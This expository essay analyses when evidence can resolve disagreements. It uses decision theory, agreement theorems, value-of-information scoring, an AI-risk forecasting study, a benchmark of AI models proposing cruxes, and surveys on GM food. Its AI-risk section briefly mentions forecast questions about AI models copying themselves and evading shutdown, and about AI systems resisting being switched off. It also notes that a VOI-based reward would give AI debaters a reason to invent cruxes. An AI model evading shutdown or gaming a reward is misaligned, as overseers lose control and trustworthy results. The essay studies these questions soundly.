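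| Verbal dispute | Nothing is left to disagree about once the parties stop using a word | Drop the word, or settle its meaning if a law or contract depends on it |

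## When can no evidence bring two parties together?

In version 2 of the assisted dying dispute, no fact would make Ana or Ben switch sides. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, can clarify what that claim requires. It describes people by their probabilities and values. A *probability* measures how likely someone thinks something is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A *value*, which economists call a utility, measures how good or bad someone thinks an outcome would be. In the theory, people choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of its values across the possible states of the world, weighted by the person's probability for each state.

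### Facts that could produce agreement

Suppose the only relevant fact Ana and Ben don't know is whether pressure on patients would be rare or common under the law. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much better (+) or worse (−) each would consider the law than the ban.

| | If pressure is rare | If pressure is common |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: Ana | +5 | −5 |
| Version 1: Ben | +5 | −5 |
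| Version 2: Ana | +11 | +1 |
| Version 2: Ben | −2 | −12 |

In version 1, Ana and Ben have the same values. Both give the relief of suffering a value of 5 and count pressure, if it became common, as a harm of 10. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that pressure would be common, so for her the expected value of the law is 5 − (0.2 × 10) = +3, and she supports it. Ben puts the chance at 90%, which gives 5 − (0.9 × 10) = −4, and he opposes it. If they learned whether pressure would be common, they would either both support the law or both oppose it.

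In version 2, Ana and Ben still count common pressure as a harm of 10. But Ana values the relief of suffering at 11, and Ben thinks that a doctor who helps to end a life does a wrong that outweighs the relief. Ana therefore scores the law at +11 if pressure is not common and +1 if it is, while Ben scores it at −2 and −12. Both of Ana's scores are positive and both of Ben's are negative, so whatever they learn about pressure, Ana will prefer the law and Ben will prefer the ban.

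In general, learning all the facts cannot bring two people to agree on what to do if they would prefer different options in every state of the world that both consider possible.

Incomplete evidence can sometimes lead two parties to agree when full knowledge would divide them. Two towns, for example, might vote on whether to share the cost of a hospital before either knows which of them will get it. Each would gain 10 if it got the hospital and lose 4 if the other town did, so they would disagree about building it if they knew the site. But if each thinks it has an even chance, both expect to gain 3 and vote to build. A town that put its chance at only 10% would expect to lose 2.6 and vote against, but it would change its vote if it learned that a coin toss would decide the site.

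The choice of site is also a crux for each town, although learning it would end their agreement. A bedrock report is a claim that there is no crux, so it has to rule out cases like this too. Version 2 has no crux because Ana prefers the law in *every* state and Ben prefers the ban in *every* state. This is easy to check with two states, but a real dispute has far too many to list, and someone may have left out the one that matters.

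### People who start with the same beliefs

In version 1, Ana and Ben differ only in their beliefs. A theorem suggests that such a disagreement shouldn't last. People's *priors* are their probabilities before they receive any of the relevant evidence, and their *posteriors* are their probabilities afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Something is *common knowledge* when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

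To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for common pressure is 20% and Ben's is 90%. Ana may also have private evidence, but any private evidence she could have, given what is common knowledge, must leave her at 20%. Otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. Since all of these possibilities lead to 20%, her probability based on the common knowledge alone must also be 20%. By the same reasoning, Ben's must be 90%. But they started with the same prior, so their probabilities based on the common knowledge alone must be equal, which contradicts the two figures.

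Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by thinking every bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to exchange and revise their figures more than once, but they will eventually reach equal figures.

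Aumann's agreement theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the parties share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi defended this assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was more cautious. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, which might count against the assumption, but could also happen because they suspect each other of bias. Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors* defends the assumption by asking where priors come from. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would want to change it back. It is less clear that people should want to undo the effect of their upbringing on their priors.

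Even a shared prior does not guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates on evidence in the standard way, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman constructs examples in which people share a prior, meet the other three conditions and know each other's posteriors, yet disagree because one of these facts is not common knowledge. So a lasting disagreement about pressure would not prove that Ana or Ben was irrational, or even that they had started with different priors.

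### People who start with different beliefs

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about the merging of opinions between people who start with different prior probabilities and then see the same stream of evidence. The main condition is *absolute continuity*, which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe as agreement about which events are possible. If one person gives an event a probability of zero, the other must too. Otherwise, their probabilities can differ by any amount.

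Under this condition, each person is certain that their opinions will *merge*, meaning the largest gap between their probabilities for any event will shrink towards zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the condition can hold in only one direction. If Ben considers possible everything that Ana does, but Ana rules out something that Ben considers possible, the theorem guarantees only that Ana expects their opinions to merge.

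A survey could have this effect in version 1. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a nurse chosen at random has a 60% chance of reporting pressure if it is common and a 20% chance if it is rare. Each nurse who reports pressure triples the odds that it is common, and each nurse who reports none halves them. If 4 out of 20 nurses report pressure, Ana's probability that it is common drops from 20% to nearly zero, and Ben's drops from 90% to about 1%, so he now supports the law.

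The theorem itself assumes an endless supply of evidence that eventually settles every question, and it doesn't specify how long merging takes. Merging is "certain" only in the sense that the two people themselves give it a probability of 1. They must also agree about what the evidence would look like in each state, as Ana and Ben did with the nurses.

### When one person rules out what the other thinks possible

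Updating on evidence multiplies a prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. If Ben assigned zero probability to pressure being rare, he could see the same survey as Ana and remain certain that pressure was common.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, worked out what happens when two people agree only partly about what is possible. They assume that any finite piece of evidence the first person thinks possible is also possible for the second. They then split the first person's beliefs into a part that fits with what the second thinks possible and a part that the second rules out. If the first part makes up 70% of those beliefs, the first person must think there is a 70% chance that their opinions will merge, a 30% chance that they will end up as far apart as they can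 be, and no chance of anything in between.

Two people may never agree on whether a coin is fair, however many tosses they see. One thinks there is a 30% chance that it is exactly fair and spreads the remaining 70% evenly over every possible bias. The other spreads the full 100% evenly. Because there are infinitely many possible biases, the second person gives each exact value, including exactly fair, a probability of zero. If the coin is fair, enough tosses will make the first person practically certain that it is, but the second will still give this a probability of zero.

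Two people can disagree completely about whether a coin is exactly fair, one certain that it is and the other certain that it isn't, and still give almost the same odds on the next toss. For most purposes, their disagreement doesn't matter. Nielsen and Stewart make a similar point when they argue that failing absolute continuity is a poor test of radical disagreement. If one person gives an event a probability of zero and another gives it one in a million, they fail the condition even though they are very close, while two people at 1% and 99% may satisfy it.

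### When they read the evidence differently

People can also agree about what is possible and still draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two experts forecast an election in which each of two parties has two possible candidates. They then learn who won each primary. One expert thinks the first party chose its weaker candidate, and lowers their estimate of its chance of winning from 5/12 to 1/3. The other thinks it chose its stronger one, and raises their estimate from 7/12 to 2/3. Both updated correctly, and their estimates are now further apart.

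The same evidence moves two people in opposite directions whenever one thinks it more likely if a claim is true and the other thinks it more likely if the claim is false. Suppose a hospital that offers assisted dying has received no complaints of pressure. Ana takes this as a sign that pressure is rare. Ben thinks that patients under pressure would be too frightened to complain, so he becomes more worried. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved further apart after seeing the same mixed studies of whether it deters crime. Nielsen and Stewart's result means that moving apart in this way need not be irrational, though it doesn't show that those participants were reasoning well.

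More evidence may never bring Ana and Ben back together, as *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows. In the paper's model, two people watch an endless series of signals to learn which of two states they are in. They agree about what is possible but are a little unsure how often each signal would appear in each state. In the long run they learn exactly how often the signals appear, and they agree about future signals. But they may never agree about the state, because the same frequency could occur in either.

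For example, suppose Ana and Ben learn that exactly 5% of families complain. Ana thinks that rate is four times as likely if pressure is rare, and Ben thinks it is four times as likely if pressure is common. If Ana starts out 20% confident that pressure is common and Ben starts out 90% confident, they end up at about 6% and 97%. Data from a million more families would only confirm the 5% rate, so it would not bring them closer together.

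Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the signals can be enough to keep two people from agreeing, however much evidence they see. Each person can be almost sure of learning the truth and also almost sure that the other won't. Whether this happens depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. In one standard example, disagreement persists if people give fairly substantial probability to surprising signal frequencies, but not if that probability falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. People can also nearly agree for a long time, then diverge because of finer details in the data.

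It is often sensible to be unsure what a signal means. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would help a candidate for promotion, and five would help more. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

### How the failures match the philosophical accounts

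Giving every alternative a probability of zero seems a good way to model people's complete certainty about their hinge commitments. Bäumel (2015) defined certitude as a probability of 1 in a probabilistic model of *On Certainty*.

In *What hinge epistemology and Bayesian epistemology can learn from each other*, Vassend (2023) argues against treating hinges as beliefs with a probability of 1. Most hinge theorists allow that people can give up most of their hinges in the right circumstances, but no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Someone who gave the existence of physical objects a probability of 1 should also be willing to stake any amount of money on it to win a dollar, and Vassend would not. On Vassend's account, hinges matter most because they allow evidence to bear on other beliefs. Seeing a friend across the street supports the belief that she is there only if you take for granted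 that your experiences come from physical objects. If so, two people with different hinges are more like people who disagree about what a signal means than people who give each other's views a probability of zero.

The second description also fits Lynch's account of fundamental epistemic principles. Cain thinks the fossil record would look as it does only if the Earth were very old. If Abel thinks it would look much the same on a young Earth, more fossils won't bring them closer to agreement, and by the circularity argument they share no independent way to check what fossils indicate.

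Lavorerio's account, in which beliefs support one another, fits the election example better. The experts updated in opposite directions because of their other beliefs about the candidates, not because either relied on a special principle. Disagreements like this may shrink as the experts learn more about the candidates, unless the evidence leaves the same ambiguity unresolved.

Lavorerio has also grouped the hinge and principle accounts as versions of a single "Fundamental Model", because both trace deep disagreements to fundamental differences in how people form beliefs. But certainty and disagreement about signals differ mathematically, which is a reason to treat them separately. No evidence will change Ben's mind if he is certain that pressure is common, but if he only distrusts complaint records, he and Ana could look for a kind of evidence that they interpret in the same way, such as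 private interviews with patients.

None of these accounts describes version 2, where Ana and Ben could assign the same probability to everything and still choose differently. The nearest match is Fogelin's remark about preference scales, or what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude.

### Choices do not separate beliefs from values

So far the numbers in the table have been given, but in a real dispute someone would have to work them out from what Ana and Ben say and do. This is hard because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice.

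In version 1, Ben opposed the law because he thought there was a 0.9 chance of pressure, with a harm of 10 (a harm weight of 1). Suppose instead that he thinks the chance is only 0.3 but gives the harm a weight of 3, so that it counts as 30. The expected harm is still 9 and the expected value of the law is still −4, so he opposes it just as strongly. In version 1 he differs from Ana only in his beliefs, but here he nearly agrees with her about the facts and differs mainly in how bad he thinks pressure would be.

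A debater would need to know which description is right. If a study convinced everyone that the chance of pressure was 30%, the Ben with weight 1 would switch sides, but the Ben with weight 3 would switch only if the chance fell below about 17%. Pressure is still a crux on both descriptions, because either Ben would support the law if he were sure that pressure was rare, so a difference in values doesn't by itself mean that a dispute has no crux.

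Offering Ben a bet would show how likely he thinks it is that pressure is common only if a pound is worth as much to him in the state where it is common as in the state where it isn't. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if pressure turns out to be common. If a pound is worth the same to him in both states, he should be willing to pay up to 90p for the ticket if he thinks the chance is 0.9, and up to 30p if he thinks it is 0.3. Economists call values that vary with the state *state-dependent utility*, and they have long known that it makes betting an unreliable guide to belief.

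Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if some event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Her indifference fits the usual conclusion that she gives the event a probability of 1/2, but it fits equally well with her giving it a probability of 1/3 and prizes being worth twice as much to her when it happens. The same is true of all her choices, because a change in an event's probability can always be offset by a change in how much outcomes matter to her when it happens. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, likewise found that once values can depend on events, the standard theory no longer gives a unique set of probabilities.

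Some of these alternatives are far-fetched. For Ben to pay 90p for the ticket while thinking the chance was only 0.3, a pound would have to be worth 21 times as much to him if pressure were common as if it were not. Most people would reject that description, but they would do so because of a view about what money is worth to him, not because of anything he chose.

Baccelli discusses two solutions. One is to accept people's own reports of their beliefs, which economists who infer beliefs strictly from choices won't do. The other is to look at choices where people can influence what happens. Many theorists think this is the only way to recover beliefs from choices alone, though Baccelli argues that it isn't always necessary. A mediator can ask Ben how likely he thinks pressure is, but people may overstate a danger because they already oppose the policy that would create it.

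The problem is worse if Ben may not be choosing rationally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. The observer must also work out how the person gets from values to actions, including any biases. The paper proves that any set of values is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. Ben might rationally pursue what he values, he might have exactly the opposite values and be perfectly bad at pursuing them, or he might value nothing and just behave as he does.

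They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The description with opposite values is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. The description on which Ben values nothing is simpler still, since it needs only a list of what he does. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that observation can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what *ought* to be from what *is* without further premises.

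People routinely interpret one another successfully, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share many of these assumptions. Ana and Ben may not share the one that matters here. Suppose Ben still opposes the law after every reassuring study. Ana may think that he has an irrational fear of pressure, in which case he has a crux but is failing to respond to evidence about it. Ben may say that he was never mainly worried about pressure. Both descriptions fit his record of opposing the law.

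## What does a reward for finding cruxes pay when there is none?

Anyone who pays debaters for cruxes has to decide how much each crux is worth. An obvious measure is *value of information* (VOI), which is how much someone expects the answer to one question to reduce their uncertainty about another. Researchers have used it to score cruxes about the future of AI and events in the news. In version 2 of the assisted dying dispute, where no fact would change Ana's or Ben's mind, every factual question has a VOI of zero.

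### Measuring a crux in bits

VOI requires a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is *entropy*. If someone gives a claim a probability of p, their entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Someone who is certain the claim is true, or certain it is false, has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, for someone who thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. It falls slowly at first as people become more confident, so a person who is 90% sure still has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

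Now suppose this person could learn the answer to a yes-or-no question. They think there is a probability q that the answer is yes. Their probability for the original claim would become p₁ if it were yes and p₀ if it were no. The definition that Dai and colleagues use in CruxBench is then:

VOI = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)]

The part in square brackets is the uncertainty that would remain on average after learning the answer.

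Suppose Ana thinks pressure on patients is equally likely to be common or rare. In version 1, her credence (her degree of confidence) that the law is right would be 0.2 if she learned that pressure was common and 0.9 if she learned that it was rare, so her credence now must be the average, 0.55. In version 2, her credence stays at 0.9 whatever she learns.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
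| Ana's credence now | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Entropy now | 0.993 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Entropy if pressure is common | 0.722 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Entropy if pressure is rare | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Average entropy after learning which | 0.595 bits | 0.469 bits |
| VOI | about 0.40 bits | 0 bits |

The same calculation applies to any other factual question in version 2. If no answer would change Ana's credence, the question has a VOI of zero for her, and the same goes for Ben. A reward based purely on VOI is therefore zero for every factual question in a bedrock dispute. A debater that searched honestly and thoroughly would get the same reward as one that never looked, which gives both a reason to invent a crux.

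VOI also counts changes in confidence that are too small to change a verdict, so a reward based on it can be positive for a question that is not a crux. Suppose that in version 2 Ana's credence would rise to 0.95 if pressure were rare and fall to 0.85 if it were common. She would support the law either way, so pressure would not be a crux, but the question would still have a VOI of about 0.02 bits for her.

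VOI also depends on how sure someone is of the answer. Suppose Ben responds to the facts in version 1 just as Ana does, with a credence of 0.2 or 0.9. If he is 90% sure that pressure is common, the question is worth 0.14 bits to him. If he is 99% sure, it is worth only 0.016 bits because he thinks he already knows the answer, even though the other answer would reverse his view. A debater could then get a larger reward for a question that can't change Ana's verdict than for one that could change Ben's.

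### Looking for cruxes about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the study in 2025.

The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, including nine *superforecasters*, who have proven records of accurate prediction. The other eleven, who were more concerned, were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. At the start, the median probability of catastrophe was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

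For eight weeks the participants read, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes.

The researchers turned the most promising ideas into 33 forecasting questions that would have an answer by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants also spent about an hour on each of four questions, one of them about economic growth up to 2070. Each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. From these estimates and the participant's overall forecast of a catastrophe, the researchers calculated the probability of a catastrophe that the participant's forecasts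 implied if the answer was no.

An example in the study shows what counted as a good crux. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI models will be found to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they are, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. By the formula above, this question is worth about 0.015 bits to her. That is only 2% of the 0.72 bits she would gain from learning whether a catastrophe will happen, but it is close to the scores of the concerned group's best questions.

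Rosenberg and colleagues reported this percentage of the maximum as well as the raw VOI, because confident people have less uncertainty to remove. Someone who gives a claim a 25% probability could gain 0.81 bits from learning the truth, while someone who gives it 0.1% could gain about 0.01. A reward measured in bits would favour debaters who informed undecided people, but the people on each side of a moral dispute may be very confident.

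Six questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group. One asked whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year up to 2030, and another whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Some of these zeros may reflect poor wording. Two of the six concerned *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. Both groups considered this idea important, and differently worded questions about it scored much higher.

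### How far the best cruxes would close the gap

VOI measures one person's uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether an answer would bring two people closer together. To measure that, Rosenberg and colleagues used *value of discrimination* (VOD), which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they would disagree, on average, after learning the answer. VOD is positive if the answer would narrow the disagreement and negative if it would widen it. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

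In version 1, if Ana is 20% sure that pressure is common and Ben is 90% sure, their credences in the law are 0.76 and 0.27. Learning whether pressure is common would eliminate this gap, since both would move to 0.2 if it is and 0.9 if it isn't. No question in the AI study came close to eliminating a gap.

The best question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair on this question were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point on average, or roughly 5%.

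A yes would raise Yael's forecast from 22.9% to 30.5% and hardly move Blake's, so they would be further apart. A no would lower hers to 19.4%. Yael thinks a yes is 31.5% likely, and weighted by that estimate, the two figures average 22.9%, as they must if her forecasts are consistent. The gap narrows on average only because Blake thinks a yes is just 15% likely and the researchers used a compromise between the two estimates.

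If two people agree about how likely each answer to a question is, they can't expect learning the answer to narrow the gap, in percentage points, between their probabilities for the disputed claim. This is close to Sabien's requirement that the parties to a double crux disagree about the crux itself. A debater looking for a convergent crux should therefore start with questions on which the parties would bet differently.

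Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the one with the highest VOI for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say their own estimate of the risk had halved. Its VOI was about 0.02 bits for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. It also had the most negative VOD of any question. In the median pair for this question, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire put it at one in a billion. Riley would drop to 15% if the answer was yes and rise to about 34% if it was no, while Claire would not move either way. Since both thought a yes was unlikely, the gap between them would probably widen.

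A reward based on the concerned group's value of information (VOI) would therefore have been highest for the question that would drive the groups furthest apart. That question could still be worth rewarding, because it reveals whose judgment each side trusts.

### What the cruxes left unexplained

By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the policy response to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments. Small changes may be normal in projects like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

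Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that 2030 might be too early to provide much evidence about 2100. The groups disagreed less about the longer term. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

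Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought that past trends were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people who reasoned as that group did would change their minds. The researchers did not know why the groups reasoned so differently.

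This resembles the dispute between Cain and Abel more than the one between Ana and Ben, since the two sides disagree about what counts as good evidence. It may also be partly a diffuse disagreement. The researchers did not ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together, so they can't say whether many small cruxes would explain most of the gap. They also pointed out that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to have one question that would settle much, because if such a question existed, they would probably disagree less already.

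The study was about forecasts, not values. Both groups thought a catastrophe would be terrible, and one sceptic said even a 1% risk was high. *Why They Disagree*, which analyses arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, also notes that the disputes persist even though both sides want to avoid catastrophe. If the best crux can close only 5% of the gap between people who want the same outcome, a low score for every crux tried is weak evidence that the parties have different values.

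The results are also dated, because participants made their forecasts shortly after the release of GPT-4. Many of the sceptics came from an earlier tournament, in which superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI models reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from that tournament that had an answer by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. So early results haven't shown which kind of forecaster to trust about 2100.

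People's answers about what would change their minds can also be unreliable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two incidents in which AI killed increasing numbers of people would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on much the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than their overall forecast. They also tended to say that new policies would change their estimates very little, yet some lowered their forecasts that spring because of the policy response.

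### Letting a market keep score

CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues released in September 2026, avoids this problem by using prediction markets. In these markets people bet on future events, and the price of a bet reflects how likely traders think the event is. The researchers selected 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. Eight AI models each had to propose one crux for every question, as follows:

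1. The model receives the market question and up to ten news articles from before the start of a set period of up to 30 days. It can't search the web.
2. It proposes a yes-or-no question that should have an answer within that period.
3. Another AI model searches the news to find out what the answer was and when it became known.
4. The researchers compare the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after it.

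If the price moves a lot, the crux scores well. The scoring has to deal with the fact that only one answer ever arrives. If a suspect is arrested, nobody can observe what the price would have been without an arrest, so nobody can calculate the full VOI formula for that crux. Dai and colleagues instead measured the size of each change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a price that moves from p to p′, this is:

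KL = p′ log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

In version 1, Ana's credence would move from 0.55 to either 0.2 or 0.9. The first change scores 0.37 bits and the second 0.42 bits. She thinks they are equally likely, so the average is 0.40 bits, the same as her VOI. The average score equals the VOI whenever a person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might move to. Averaging scores over many cruxes can therefore estimate a model's typical VOI, although a single score can't.

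The drop in entropy has the same average, but it would give a negative score to news that makes people less sure. If a scandal reduces a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, uncertainty goes up even though the news was informative. This would matter in moral disputes, where a good argument often makes a confident person less sure.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. Choosing a moment at random within the period would have scored 0.007. The other five models scored between 0.009 and 0.012, which was not significantly better than random. Even the top three results need some caution, because the researchers tested eight models without correcting for the number of tests. Choosing the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits, but no model could be expected to match that. The developers of the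 top three models have since released newer ones, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

There is some evidence that the scores measure something useful. They had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' general ability. When Dai and colleagues gave other AI models a crux from Claude Opus 4.6 and the answer to it, those models' forecasts became more accurate. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, even though its score was only slightly lower. Many of its high-scoring cruxes concerned public announcements, which can move a market without providing much evidence about the final outcome.

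Small differences in wording could change the score a lot. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models proposed cruxes about an arrest, each worded slightly differently. When French police arrested two suspects, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and each of these cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed practically the same crux, but worded it as whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. It scored only 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when traders already expected them.

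The random score of 0.007 bits also matters for bedrock disputes. KL divergence is never negative, so every fluctuation in the price counts as information. The same would happen with people. If Ana said 0.9 on Monday and 0.85 on Tuesday for no particular reason, the formula would give about 0.018 bits, more than the best model's average on CruxBench. In version 2, the true VOI of every factual question is zero, but a reward based on this estimate would still be slightly positive because of noise. To correct for this, it would need to subtract the score that an irrelevant question gets.

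CruxBench gives a score of zero to any crux without a clear answer by a specific time, since models could otherwise benefit from asking vague questions. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of cruxes failed this test. The rule is sensible for forecasts, but if it were used for moral disputes, a debater that correctly reported that there was no crux would score the same as one that asked a meaningless question. Both would get zero, because neither named a question that could have an answer.

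### Why moral questions are harder to score

A market price is useful evidence because traders lose money when they are wrong. The market on the Louvre jewels closed on a fixed date, and by then everyone could see whether any had been returned. No comparable event will show whether an assisted dying law is right, so a market could not pay out on it. People could bet on whether the legislature will pass the law, but the price would reflect expectations about votes. A scandal involving the bill's sponsor might move that price sharply without giving Ana or Ben any reason to change their minds.

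Rosenberg and colleagues' method doesn't need a market. A researcher could ask Ana how confident she would be in the law if pressure were common, how confident if it were rare, and how likely each is. Her answers are enough to calculate VOI. The researcher could also check them for consistency, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they discarded about 2% of their data as incoherent. But consistent answers can still be wrong. People in 2100 will be able to judge whether the AI forecasts were reasonable, but nothing will ever show whether Ana's 0.9 was too high.

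It isn't even clear what the 0.9 measures. A moral realist can treat it as Ana's probability that the law really is right. An expressivist would need another interpretation, perhaps how firmly she supports the law. A researcher could avoid the issue by asking whether she would vote for the law after learning each fact. Her vote is observable, but a moving speech or pressure from friends could also change it, so a reward based on her vote would partly reward persuasion.

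Both methods also depend on cruxes that events can settle, but some cruxes in a moral dispute may be moral claims. Suppose Ben would support the law if he believed that helping a patient to die is morally no different from switching off a ventilator at the patient's request. No study could settle this, but an argument might convince him. The VOI formula can give the claim a positive value, because his credence in the law depends on it. CruxBench would score it at zero, because there is no date on which anyone could announce the answer. Even if every factual question had a VOI of zero, a bedrock report about this dispute would be false, because Ben has a crux.

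## How can a bedrock difference be told from a crux not yet found?

Ben says that no fact would make him support the assisted dying law. In version 2 of the dispute this is true, but he might say the same if he had a crux he had never noticed, or if he couldn't imagine that pressure on patients would be rare. We can't tell which is the case by watching what he chooses, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Someone has to question him. Psychologists have tried several ways of questioning people who say nothing would change their minds, and much of the evidence comes from a long argument about genetically modified food.

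### Asking whether any facts would matter

The simplest test is to ask. In 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

- They do not oppose it.
- It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
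- Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not.

Scott and colleagues counted people as *absolutists* if they opposed genetic modification and wanted to prohibit it whatever the benefits and risks. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opponents, and 71% of the opponents were absolutists. The researchers thought this explained why so many Americans firmly oppose a technology they admit they know little about, since people don't need to know much about the risks if their opposition rests on a moral value.

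Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found even higher figures when they surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. Among opponents, 81.3% in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France wanted a ban regardless of risks and benefits. These people also considered the issue more important than other opponents did, were less willing to eat the food and were more willing to campaign against it. But these differences show only that people who call themselves immovable feel strongly, and strong feelings can rest on a mistaken belief about danger.

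One reason for doubt is that when the 2013 survey by Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, 72% of people gave absolutist answers. It is hard to believe that so many Americans would keep a ban on such fishing if lifting it would prevent a famine. More likely, many of them never considered that possibility.

### Other explanations for the answers

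Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein make this objection about food in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They call the survey answers "empty absolutism" because they are predictions about a hypothetical world, and people are bad at predicting how they would react to one. They ask readers whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Almost everyone will say yes and be unable to imagine any benefits, yet they oppose it because it harms children. Someone who believes that genetically modified food causes cancer may answer the survey in the same way.

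Gray and Schein also reanalysed the 2013 data. Among absolutists, how risky they thought the food was best predicted their support for legal restrictions, and disgust added almost nothing to the prediction. Perceived risk predicted the views of absolutists slightly better than those of other opponents (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.41), although people who truly ignored consequences should show no such link. Gray and Schein grant that disgust best predicted which opponents described themselves as absolutists.

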